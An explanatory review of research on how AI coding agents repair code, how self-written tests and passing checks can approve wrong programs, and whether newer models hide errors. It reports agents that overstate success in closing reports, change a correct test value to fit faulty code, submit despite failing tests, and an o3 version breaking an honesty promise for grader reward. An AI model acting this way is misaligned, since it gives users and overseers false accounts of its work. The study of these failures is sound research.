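The program and the repairing model were the same in both columns, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons available. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human explanations contained blocks of code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution.

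The same paper found that weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model explained the failure. The 2023 version of GPT-4 was limited by how well it could diagnose errors as well as how well it could write fixes. The size of the effect is now mainly of historical interest, because a current model would need less help and the sample of 40 programs is small.

Adnan and Kuhn built a tool to help with the diagnosis automatically. When a program failed an assertion, the tool ran it again and wrote each variable's value in a comment beside the line that set it. For the median function and the input `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the comments would show that `ordered` is `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and that the last line returns 3. A model with the correct rule for even-length lists would identify the error from these values, but a model with the wrong definition of a median would treat 3 as correct.

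They tested the tool on programs that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to repair in five rounds with ordinary error messages. Assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench (a benchmark of practical tasks that use Python libraries), 93% on LiveCodeBench and all of them on HumanEval. Given the annotated programs, the models repaired 299 of 1,014 programs on BigCodeBench (29.5%) by the paper's detailed count, although its abstract gives 26.7%. The share of programs that the models resubmitted unchanged also fell from 28% to 8%.

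The tool barely improved results on LiveCodeBench, even on tests whose inputs and expected outputs the models could see. Adnan and Kuhn think that wrong answers to competition problems come more often from a bad algorithm or a misread condition than from a slip in the code. They did not label the causes of the failures, so this is a guess, but it fits the median example well. Showing the values from one failing test also worked better overall than showing them all, which supports the point that more information doesn't always help.

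### Repairing compared with starting again

Generating a new program usually worked better than repairing the old one in Gu and colleagues' experiment, where the only feedback to the model was that its program was wrong. More detailed error messages narrow the gap and sometimes make repair the better method.

In Arimbur's comparison on HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% of the problems with up to five repair attempts and 79.9% with five independent attempts. Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), and the two methods tied at 92.7% for Qwen3 32B. Repair also used fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. However, the independent attempts used a more random setting than the repairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair.

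Adnan and Kuhn gave annotated repair and resampling the same number of attempts on their leftover problems. On BigCodeBench, repair solved 299 and resampling solved 227. On HumanEval, repair solved 21 and resampling 20. On LiveCodeBench, resampling led 29 to 22, a difference that could easily be chance. Repair's advantage on BigCodeBench was largest for the biggest model, which solved 58 problems with repair and 34 with resampling. A strong model that starts again often writes much the same wrong program, so an error message gives it information that another attempt would not.

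Starting with several different programs seems to help in either case. For GPT-4 on APPS, Olausson and colleagues found that ten first attempts with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as the same number of independent attempts. Two first attempts with ten repairs each did slightly worse, at 0.97 times. If all the first attempts misread the task in the same way, many rounds of repair will probably refine the code without correcting the misreading.

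### When a passing test is worse than no feedback

A report that all tests pass can be true and still mislead. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found this with probabilistic programs, which describe how a set of data might have arisen and leave some quantities unknown. A sampling tool then estimates those quantities from the data.

Suppose a shop counts its complaints each day. A model might write a program that describes the counts with a Poisson distribution, a common choice in which the variance equals the mean. If the shop gets 4 complaints a day on average but the variance is 20, the program will run and return a sensible-looking average, but it will badly underestimate the chance of a day with 15 complaints. The code doesn't look wrong, because a Poisson distribution would suit other data.

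Xu and colleagues asked nine models to write 45 such programs each from neutral descriptions. Of the programs that ran, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o mini) were statistically wrong, and the unit tests caught none of them. The paper's unit tests check only that a program runs and returns finite numbers in the right arrangement, so they could not have caught these faults.

Their alternative is to check the program against the data. One such check uses the fitted program to simulate many new data sets and computes a statistic *T* for each, such as the spread or the number of zeros. If *u* is the share of simulated data sets in which *T* is at least as large as in the real data, the check computes

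*p* = min(*u*, 1 − *u*)

and reports a problem when *p* is below 0.01. In the complaints example, the simulated counts would have a standard deviation of about 2, while the real one is about 4.5. Hardly any simulation would reach 4.5, so *p* would be close to 0. The message to the model then describes the mismatch in the spread without naming a better distribution. Other checks look at data held back from the fitting and at whether the sampling tool worked properly. The paper calls the whole set calibration feedback.

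The researchers then had seven of the more capable models repair 98 of the wrong programs, with different feedback each time.

| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Calibration checks | 84% |
| Review by a language model | 71% |
| Checklist of good statistical practice | 63% |
| "All tests pass", with a summary of the data | 46% |
| No feedback | 46% |
| "All tests pass" | 36% |

The 84% is probably higher than an ordinary user would get, because the checks include a comparison with a known correct program, which the user wouldn't have. In a separate experiment with planted faults, the checks detected 88% of them with that comparison and 62% to 78% without it. Even so, a message that describes how the output disagrees with the data is clearly more useful here than one that only confirms the program ran.

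More oddly, telling the model that all tests passed worked less well than giving it no feedback. The wording of the requests partly explains this. With no feedback, the model was still told that its program might be wrong and that it should produce a corrected version. In the test condition, it was told that every check had passed, which is a reason to leave the program alone.

A short calculation shows how large the effect of a misplaced pass can be. Let *r* be the probability that a program is wrong before any test, and let *d* be the share of wrong programs that the test catches. If the test never rejects a correct program, the probability that a program is wrong after it passes is

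*r*(1 − *d*) / (*r*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *r*).

The test catches none of these statistical faults (*d* = 0), so a program with a 50% chance of being wrong still has a 50% chance after passing. A reader who assumes that the test catches 80% of faults would put the chance at about 17% and see little reason to keep looking. Models may not reason in these terms, but their behaviour is consistent with treating the pass as stronger evidence than it was.

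The effect varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired half of its wrong programs with no feedback and none after reading that all tests had passed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's repair rate rose from 50% to 75%. Each figure is based on only a handful of programs. The overall pattern is better supported, since the same researchers found a statistically significant drop in their experiment with planted faults. An agent that runs its own program and sees no traceback is in a similar position to a model told that all tests passed, unless it takes into account that a clean run is weak evidence of correct code.

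### An experiment that would isolate the message

These comparisons don't show how much of the difference between loud and silent failures comes from the message. Name errors nearly always produce an informative traceback and logic errors almost never do, so the type of fault and the quality of the message change together. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to keep the faulty program the same and change only the feedback the model gets about it.

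*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much an error message helps. Three small models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, worked on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed the visible tests. Each model had four more attempts per case under each of several conditions. Judging by the published differences, the models solved 8 cases when they saw only their failed code, 11 when they also saw generic remarks formatted like test results, and 26 when they saw the code with the real test results. They also solved 26 when they started again without the failed code or any feedback.

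So the real results helped more than text that only looked like them, although the difference reversed in a small additional sample. They may mainly have undone the harm of showing the model its own failed code. Models this small are a poor guide to current ones, which can use error messages much better.

*VIBEPASS* (2026) compares repairs of the same faulty programs when the model has no test, is given a failing test, or writes its own test. In all three conditions, however, the model is told that a bug exists.

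A fuller experiment would use current models and include correct programs among the faulty ones, so that a model that changes everything would pay for it. Each program would go to the model several times, with a different message each time:

- no message at all
- a statement that the program is wrong
- the same statement with the faulty line
- a failing input with the expected and actual outputs
- an irrelevant text of the same length
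- a report that all tests pass

A further group of attempts would start from scratch with the same amount of computation.

The most informative part would be to swap the messages that loud and silent failures normally produce. For the misspelled `orderd`, the model would get the code without the traceback. For the wrong median, it would get a message as specific as a traceback, with the location of the fault (the last line) and the reason (a list of even length needs the average of two values). If models still repaired most name errors without the traceback, much of the gap between 77% and 45% would come from the faults themselves. If they repaired logic errors at the same rate as name errors once the message was equally specific, the gap would come mainly from the content of the message.

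## Whether a passing self-check shows that the code is right

In most of these repair experiments, a person or a benchmark supplied the failing test. A coding agent working for an ordinary user rarely has such a test for code it has just written. It can run the code and write its own tests, and a failed `assert` would throw an error where the faulty code itself does not. But this works only if the agent puts the right expected value in the test.

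### How a self-written test can approve a wrong answer

Suppose an agent has written the three-line median function and adds this test:

```python
def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3
```

The faulty function passes this test. A correct function returns 2.5 and fails on the last line, which expects 3. An agent that trusted the test would get an error message about working code and might edit the code until it returned 3.

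The agent could have arrived at 3 in two ways. It may have misread the task, so that the test repeats the misunderstanding in the code. Or it may have run the function, seen 3 and copied that number into the test, which then shows only that the function's output hasn't changed. Agents also check their work by printing values without specifying what they expect. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examines how agents on SWE-bench Verified use both printed values and assertions. A printed 3 raises no error, so the agent has to notice that the number is wrong.

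A self-written test can catch code that throws an error even when the test expects the wrong value. For example, any test that reaches a misspelled name will expose it. Self-written tests are therefore best at finding these errors, which were already the easiest to find.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) describes experiments in which models wrote programs, ran them on tests and revised them until every test passed. With the benchmarks' own tests, pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP rose significantly over the rounds of revision. With tests the models wrote themselves, some pass rates fell below those of the first attempts. A few wrong expected values are enough to cause this. If each expected value has a 90% chance of being correct and the mistakes are independent, ten tests are all correct only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. A correct program would then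 fail at least one test about 65% of the time.

Tests for real projects are harder to write. *REAgent* (2026), which describes a system for fixing reported problems, counts a model's test script as correct if it reproduces the reported bug, passes once the developers' own fix is applied, and raises no false alarm about existing behaviour. Only 12.97% of scripts met this standard when a model wrote them directly. The system's more structured method raised the average to between 23.44% and 46.41%, and running it for more rounds produced more correct scripts. Even these imperfect tests improved the repairs.

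A model that writes correct programs doesn't necessarily write good tests either. The finite element study, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, also asked 15 models to write tests that accept a correct program and reject known faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the highest share of correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra did best on tests, with 82.6%. The much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna came third on tests (74.3%), although only 54.1% of its programs were correct.

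### What agents find when they check their first solution

Luo and colleagues measured how often agents' checks are right. They ran ten agents three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the command that first completed a solution. The researchers then replayed each run up to that point and graded the result with the official tests.

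In one run, an agent had to finish a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language for machine-checked proofs. It wrote a complete proof, which failed the official tests on replay. The agent then ran the Coq compiler, got an error about one step, fixed that step and compiled the file successfully. Luo and colleagues count this as a wrong first solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

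The agents checked their first solution in 99.53% of runs, although they were not instructed to. They detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.36% of those they detected. The solution was right only 51.52% of the time when a check reported no error, and wrong 92.65% of the time when a check reported one.

The detection rate for silent failures alone is probably below 61%, because the study counts failed builds and missing files together with wrong output. The Coq error, for example, was a loud failure. The study also counts an error as detected if the output plainly shows it, even if the agent at first overlooks it. But the study labels only the checks an agent makes before its first repair, and later checks may find more errors.

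These checks are useful. The share of correct solutions rose from 31.93% to 57.34% between the first solution and the end of the run.

### How the value of a pass depends on the first attempt

About half of the solutions that passed the check were right, but that figure depends heavily on how many first solutions were right. In this study, the share of right solutions that passed the check (*c*) was 0.9025, and the share of wrong solutions that the check detected (*d*) was 0.6143. The table applies these rates to 100 solutions, first with the actual share of right ones (about 32) and then with an invented share of 90. The few checks without a usable result count as passes if the solution was wrong and as reported errors if it was right.

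| | 32 of 100 right | 90 of 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the check passes | 29 | 81 |
| Wrong, but the check passes | 26 | 4 |
| Wrong, and the check reports an error | 42 | 6 |
| Right, but the check reports an error | 3 | 9 |
| Passes that are correct | 52% | 95% |
| Reported errors that are real | 93% | 41% |

The agent checks equally well in both columns. With 90 right solutions, a pass is nearly always correct, but mostly because few solutions were wrong. Most reported errors are then false alarms, so an agent that acts on all of them will edit working code more often than broken code.

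The check's effect is easier to see in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by *c* / (1 − *d*), which is about 2.3 here. This raises the odds from 32:68 to about 11:10 in the first column, and from 9:1 to about 21:1 in the second.

The stronger agents in the study got more first solutions right and repaired far more of the errors they found, but they detected a smaller share of their wrong solutions.

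| Agent | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Passes that were correct | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% |

By the same formula, a pass from Qwen3.5-9B multiplies the odds that the code is right by about 3.1, and a pass from GPT-5.5 by only 1.8. The gap may come from the kinds of errors each model makes, so it doesn't show that the small model is the better checker. A weak model probably leaves more solutions that crash or lack a required file, while a strong model's remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones its own check misses. This is a guess, because the study did not sort the errors by type.

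### Mistakes that stay in the code as a project grows

Each TerminalBench task ends with one solution. In ordinary development, an agent builds the next feature on top of the last one, and a silent failure stays in the code unless somebody finds it. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on this kind of work, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of its 73 tasks splits the history of one feature in a real project into 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a run, then one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and then support for files as input.

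The agent receives one specification at a time and keeps the same conversation and files throughout. Hidden tests grade every stage, but nobody tells the agent the result, and the next stage starts from whatever code it has produced.

The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but got the whole feature right in only 28.5% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%. After passing a stage, the agents met the new requirements of the next stage 70.2% of the time, compared with only 22.6% after failing one. Hard tasks account for part of this gap, but most of it remained when Wang and colleagues compared agents at the same stage of the same task (72.6% and 29.0%).

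In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier mistake. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the mistake in 34 of them. With so few cases, the repair rate is only a rough estimate, but the agent evidently left most mistakes unrepaired because it didn't notice them.

The agents' own tests poorly predicted whether their code was correct. Of the stages that ended with a passing self-written or existing test, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Claude Opus 5.5's stages were correct about as often when the final test passed (68.6%) as when it failed (68.1%). The gap was wider for GPT-6 Astra (54.5% and 46.4%). A pass was least reliable just after a failed stage, when only 24.5% of passing stages were correct.

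Unfair hidden tests don't seem to explain the failures. The researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent had tried to test every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. The specifications stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code.

### Why the studies disagree about reported errors

On TerminalBench, about 93% of reported errors were real. In the FeatureArc experiment, the code was wrong in only 54.8% of the stages that ended with a failing test. Both figures can be accurate because the researchers recorded the result at different moments.

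Suppose an agent writes a good test for the median function, gets 3 instead of the expected 2.5, corrects the code and reruns the test. Luo and colleagues would record a real error because they look at the first check, while Wang and colleagues would record a pass because they look at the last test command of the stage. Failures that remain at the end of a stage are those the agent could not repair or decided to leave. Some come from tests that were already failing before the agent started, so they need not mean that the new code is wrong.

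In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated or already existed before the stage. Nearly half of these stages passed the hidden tests, so the agents may often have been right. But they could have checked by running the same test on the earlier code, and they did so in only 23 cases.

The difference in timing also explains why a final pass is such weak evidence that the code is right. If every agent kept working until its own tests passed, every submission would come with a pass, so the user couldn't use a pass to tell which submissions are right.

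Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, come close to measuring how often code is wrong after passing a self-check. They gave ten agents 280 series of 20 requests each, drawn from 140 Python projects, and started a new conversation for every request. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Hidden tests failed 8.6% of all submissions and 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run.

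These real data cover a case much like the second column of the arithmetic, but the result is less favourable. At the rates from TerminalBench, a pass should have raised the share of correct submissions from 91.4% to about 96%, but it rose only to 91.7% because the agents had already fixed the errors their tests could find. The hidden tests also slightly understate how often the agents were right, since a second model that reran doubtful cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 recorded failures to the tests.

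### Where the checks go wrong

The finite element study gives the most detailed account of causes. It covers 249 runs in which an agent could test its program but submitted a wrong one. Language models sorted the weaknesses in the agents' checks into six kinds, and a run can have more than one. The last column shows what each kind would look like for the median function.

| Weakness in the check | Share of the 249 runs | Equivalent for the median function |
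|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 73.1% | Trying only lists of odd length |
| Only general properties | 70.3% | Checking that the result lies between the smallest and largest numbers |
| The same error in the test and the code | 28.5% | Expecting 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` |
| A changed test or a failure explained away | 12.0% | Replacing a correct 2.5 with 3 |
| An edit after the last test | 6.0% | Rewriting the last line and submitting it untested |
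| An assertion too weak to fail | 4.4% | Accepting any answer within 1 of the right one |

The two most common weaknesses, testing only a simple case and relying on a property that wrong programs can share, often occur together. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. On the same task, GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix as confirmation that its formulas were right. Both checks are reasonable and would catch some mistakes, but many wrong programs pass them too.

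In one of the rarer but more striking cases, Kimi K3 calculated a correct expected value for a test, but when its program gave a different result, the model replaced the value with a calculation that matched the program. In another, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test that allowed an error larger than the movement it was meant to measure, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

These percentages come only from runs that ended in a wrong submission. Successful agents may have used equally narrow tests and happened to write correct code, so the table shows which weaknesses let the errors through but not how much each one raises the risk.

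Agents also test new behaviour without checking that the old behaviour still works. In 44% of the first failures in a series in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the agent broke something that had worked before, usually something it had added for an earlier request. In one series, GPT-5.6 gave the command-line library Cleo three markers that turn a Python function into a command. Each marker worked on its own. The next request was to allow users to combine them. In a new conversation, the agent saw that the markers were only one commit old, decided that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote them. All 41 tests it ran on that part of the library passed, but two of the three markers no longer worked on their own.

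Such breakage was much rarer in the FeatureArc experiment. Of the runs in which the new behaviour passed at every stage, only 7.3% had broken some of that behaviour by the end. This may be because those agents kept a single conversation and could still see what earlier stages had required. The measures also differ, so the comparison is rough.

Sometimes the agent's own test reveals the fault and the agent submits the code anyway. Cuadron and Gupta examined a separate sample of 300 failed submissions from five models. In at least 43 of them, the agent's test output had named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the agent had never reported it as fixed.

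### A tester that cannot see the code

If the main problem is that the same agent writes both the code and the expected values, dividing the work should help. The finite element researchers tried this with two agents. The coder wrote the program, and the tester wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run a compiled copy of the program but could not read its source code. It reused its tests on every new version, and only it could approve the final submission. The coder saw the tester's written comments and the names of failed tests, but not the tests themselves, so it could not simply fit the code to them.

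In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to model the stretching of a rubber-like material and found that its output matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra, as the tester, tried other shapes and loads, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Four still failed after a first correction. Astra then shifted the material's whole edge by the same distance, which should have shifted every interior point equally, but one ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then and the official tests.

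When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, 79 of 85 approved programs were right (about 93%). When they switched roles, 75 of 85 were right (88%). Astra had been right 82.4% of the time and Fable 87.1% when each wrote a program in one go without running it.

This is promising, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separating the roles. The pairs could run code and revise it many times, and the researchers did not test either model alone with the same budget. Sixteen of the 170 approved programs were wrong, and a tester that misreads the task will still approve a program with the same misreading.

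Simpler outside evidence also helps. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair after each failed request, the share of series completed rose from 51% to 59% on average. Starting a new conversation on the same faulty code without this message did not help. A single false alarm did little harm, since about 98% of the repair rounds that followed a random rejection of correct work left it correct. But the damage adds up over 20 requests. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of series completed by at most 2 percentage points, while rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain.

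### What agents report when they finish

A user often sees only the agent's closing message, not the code or the tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such messages from real conversations between developers and agents with records of what the agents had done. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

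To see what kinds of claims these were, they studied 339 others from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Claims that users catch may differ from those they miss, so this percentage might not hold for reports in general.

Many of these claims rested on real tests. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported that it was done, but it had pushed to the wrong place. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. A third filtered a code checker's output down to the summary lines and reported that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error.

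Cuadron and Gupta's figures suggest that an agent's confident closing message is no reassurance that its code is right. In a sample of 600 submissions from five models, the agent's last test run had passed and it had claimed success in 61.3% of the failed submissions, compared with 49.7% of the correct ones. This combination was more common among failed submissions for all five models, though the difference was tiny for Kimi K3.

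Checking an agent's report against the record of what it did is easier than checking its code. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that looks for evidence of each claim in the agent's commands and their output. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When only asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. Such a detector would catch an agent that falsely claims to have run a test, but it would have nothing to flag if the agent wrote the median test above, ran it and truthfully reported that it had passed.

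### Whether stronger models close the gap

Better models make fewer mistakes, so their code is more often right when it passes their own checks. It is less clear that they are better at noticing the mistakes they still make. The strongest agents on TerminalBench detected only about half of their wrong first solutions, and Claude Opus 5.5's final test results were almost no help in predicting whether its stages were correct. This is surprising because Anthropic's models have successfully found logic bugs in other people's code. One difference is that a model searching SQLite for bugs has been told to look for them, whereas an agent finishing a task has a reason to stop.

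Training does seem to make models better at checking their work. Luo and colleagues had small Qwen models write a first solution and the stronger GLM-5.2 check and repair it, then trained the small models on GLM-5.2's part of the work. The share of TerminalBench tasks the small models solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. A little over half of the average gain came from what they did after the first solution, and the rest from better first solutions.

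None of these comparisons tests different models on the same mistakes. To settle the question, researchers could collect finished programs from many models, half of them correct and half silent failures, and have each agent check the whole set as if it had just written them, with the ability to run the code and write tests. If newer models caught more of the wrong programs without flagging more of the correct ones, they would be getting better at catching silent failures. If their detection rate stayed flat, their passing self-checks would be getting more reliable only because they write fewer wrong programs.

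Cuadron and Gupta tested something close to a self-check in code review. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged the same 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 matching correct ones, and were right 53% of the time on average. Some approved nearly everything, and others rejected about half of the correct programs. The result does not carry over directly to an agent checking its own code, because the agent has worked through the task, while the reviewers were given a finished program.

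It would also help to give some of the agents one correct example, such as the median of `[1, 2, 3, 4]` being 2.5. If detection rose sharply on programs whose bugs the example does not reveal, the agents would mainly have been misunderstanding the task. If detection barely changed, they would more likely be trying too few kinds of input, and a stronger model or a longer list of cases to try might fix that without supplying any correct answers.

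## Whether the faults in AI-written code are becoming quieter

Some programmers believe that code from newer models crashes less often than code from older ones but fails silently more often. Jamie Twiss, who heads a company that builds credit-risk models, argued this in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, an essay IEEE Spectrum published in January 2026. According to Twiss, code from GPT-5-generation models often ran without an error but did the wrong thing, sometimes because the model had removed safety checks or made up output in the right format.

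Twiss supported the claim with a small test. A short Python program loaded a table, tried to add 1 to a missing column called `index_value`, and stopped with an error. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code with no commentary. No correct fix exists, because the problem is in the data. GPT-4 nearly always pointed out the missing column or added code that would report it, and GPT-4.1 usually printed the table's columns for the user to check. All ten times, GPT-5 added 1 to each row's position in the table instead, so the program ran but filled a new column with meaningless numbers.

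Ten out of ten is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from a single prompt. The name `index_value` could be read as a clumsy reference to the row's position, so GPT-5's guess wasn't absurd, and the ban on commentary discouraged the most useful reply. GPT-5 was also soon overtaken by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. Willison (2026) called them an inflection point that opened up much harder coding problems, and *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) also treats their arrival as a turning point. Neither source measured silent failures. If people give better models harder tasks, that alone could change the mix of faults.

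Faults in AI-written code could seem quieter for at least three reasons. Tools that run and repair code may filter out the faults that throw errors, training may teach models to write code that suppresses errors, or people may notice silent failures more now that crashes are rarer.

### How a repair loop changes the mix

In a hypothetical batch of 100 faulty programs, 40 fail loudly and 60 fail silently. An agent's run-and-repair loop fixes 36 of the loud ones and detects none of the silent ones. Silent faults now make up 60 of the remaining 64, so their share has risen from 60% to 94%, although the loop created no new ones.

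More generally, suppose a batch has *L* loud and *S* silent failures, and the loop repairs a fraction *r*_L of the loud ones and *r*_S of the silent ones. The ratio of silent to loud failures changes from *S*/*L* to

(*S*/*L*) × (1 − *r*_S) / (1 − *r*_L).

In the example, the second factor is 1/0.1, so the ratio grows tenfold, from 1.5 to 15. It grows whenever the loop is better at repairing loud failures than silent ones. With the repair rates that Arimbur measured for name errors (77%) and wrong output (45%), the silent share of the same batch would rise only to about 78%. But in that experiment a test reported every wrong answer, and without such tests the silent share would be closer to 94%.

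Besides filtering out loud failures, a repair loop can turn some of them into silent ones. Twiss's request was in effect one round of repair, in which GPT-5 received an error message and returned code that failed silently. If the same thing happened to 10 of the 36 repaired programs in the example, the batch would end with 70 silent failures instead of 60.

Chiarotto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy*, manually sorted the errors that remained after a loop of this kind. In the loop, small open models wrote solutions to HumanEval problems, turned the examples in each problem into assertions, and revised the code after seeing the errors.

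| Model | Incorrect logic | Other main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 50% | Made-up examples with wrong answers (20%) |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 20% | Syntax (40%), endless reasoning and no code (20%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, with reasoning | 70% | Endless reasoning and no code (23%) |

The table does not show a trend over time, because the models also differ in size and in whether they reason before answering. The newest and largest of the three has the highest share of logic errors, as the filtering explanation would predict, but Qwen3-4B is newer than Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and has a much lower share. The syntax errors may not be in the solutions, because the paper describes that category as syntax errors in the assertions. The percentages are also shares of different totals, so a model with a 70% share of logic errors may still make fewer of them than a model with a 50% share.

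Stronger models show a similar pattern on real projects. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 243 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models most often went wrong in their strategy and logic, for example by fixing only part of a problem. They rarely misused their tools or looked in the wrong place. Because they could run commands as they worked, they may have caught simpler mistakes themselves, but the study has no older models for comparison.

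### Fewer crashes in the first draft

AI-written code still produces compilation and runtime errors before it is repaired. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 such errors, which seven models made on 1,651 problems in four compiled languages. Some kinds of error have become much rarer, though. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) found syntax errors in 27% of GPT-4's attempts to add specifications and proof hints to existing programs, and in 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts.

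A model that has learned the grammar of a language shifts the mix of failures toward silent ones, as a repair loop does. Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 tasks wrong, 20 with an error and 30 silently, while a newer one gets 12 wrong, 1 with an error and 11 silently. The silent share rises from 60% to 92%, but the number of silent failures falls from 30 to 11. Users of the newer model will see fewer wrong answers, but a wrong answer will be less likely to come with an error that alerts them to it.

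These numbers are invented, but *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) gives some support for the pattern. Newer versions within a model family generally produce fewer bugs, and early research on GPT-4o found mostly reasoning errors and hallucinations, such as calls to functions that do not exist. Many hallucinations of that kind crash, so they are not all silent. Arimbur's results count against the pattern. Wrong output was the most common failure at the first attempt for all seven models, and the stronger models made fewer errors but of much the same kinds, so on those short exercises their remaining faults were not noticeably quieter.

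### How training could teach a model to hide errors

Filtering and better grammar explain why silent failures make up a larger *share* of all failures. Twiss's claim is stronger because it implies that newer models write code that hides errors that older models' code would have let surface.

The plainest way to hide an error in Python is a broad `try`/`except`. Python runs the lines under `try`, and if one of them fails, it jumps to the lines under `except` instead of stopping. Here is the median function with the misspelled name again:

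```python
def median(numbers):
    try:
        ordered = sorted(numbers)
        return orderd[len(ordered) // 2]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

This version returns 0 for every list. The `except` line catches the `NameError` that would have pointed straight to the misspelling. Two other patterns do similar damage:

```python
price = row.get("price", 10.0)

def exchange_rate(currency):
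    return {"currency": currency, "rate": 1.0}
```

The first line makes up a price of 10 for any record that has none. The function below it returns a currency and a number, in the format its caller requires, but never looks up a rate. Code like this causes problems when the caller has no way to distinguish a real value from a failure. It is sometimes reasonable, as when a news site leaves out its weather panel because the forecast fails to load.

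Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, proposes that training on human feedback encourages these patterns, because people rate a program that crashes lower than one that returns something. Twiss suspected a similar cause, that models learn from whether users accept their code. Automatic tests could have the same effect. Suppose a model is trained on a task it can't solve, with a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. A program that stops with an error gets 0, while one that returns a plausible wrong value gets an average reward of *q*, where *q* is the probability that the tests miss the mistake. Training therefore favors hiding the error whenever *q* is above zero, and tests that check only the format of the output make *q* large. Tests that required an error when data are missing would reverse the incentive.

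Some evidence suggests that models learn to do whatever they think earns a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only to improve ability, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on made-up documents to give them opposite beliefs about what the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's work) rewards. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

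The same researchers measured three features of coding style, including defensive coding, which adds protection against bad input and errors. Averaged over the three features and 14 sets of tasks, o3 favored the grader's supposed preferences more as training went on. So training can make a model more responsive to its grader. However, the researchers chose those preferences themselves, and the experiment does not show that real graders reward hidden errors.

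Human raters may not reward hidden errors as reliably as Parris supposes. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), developers judged work by coding agents that sometimes took unnecessary precautions. They would have accepted without changes 38% of the runs that included such precautions and 78% of those that didn't. But these developers were looking for unnecessary precautions, not all of which hide errors. A rater who only checks whether a program runs might well prefer the version that never crashes.

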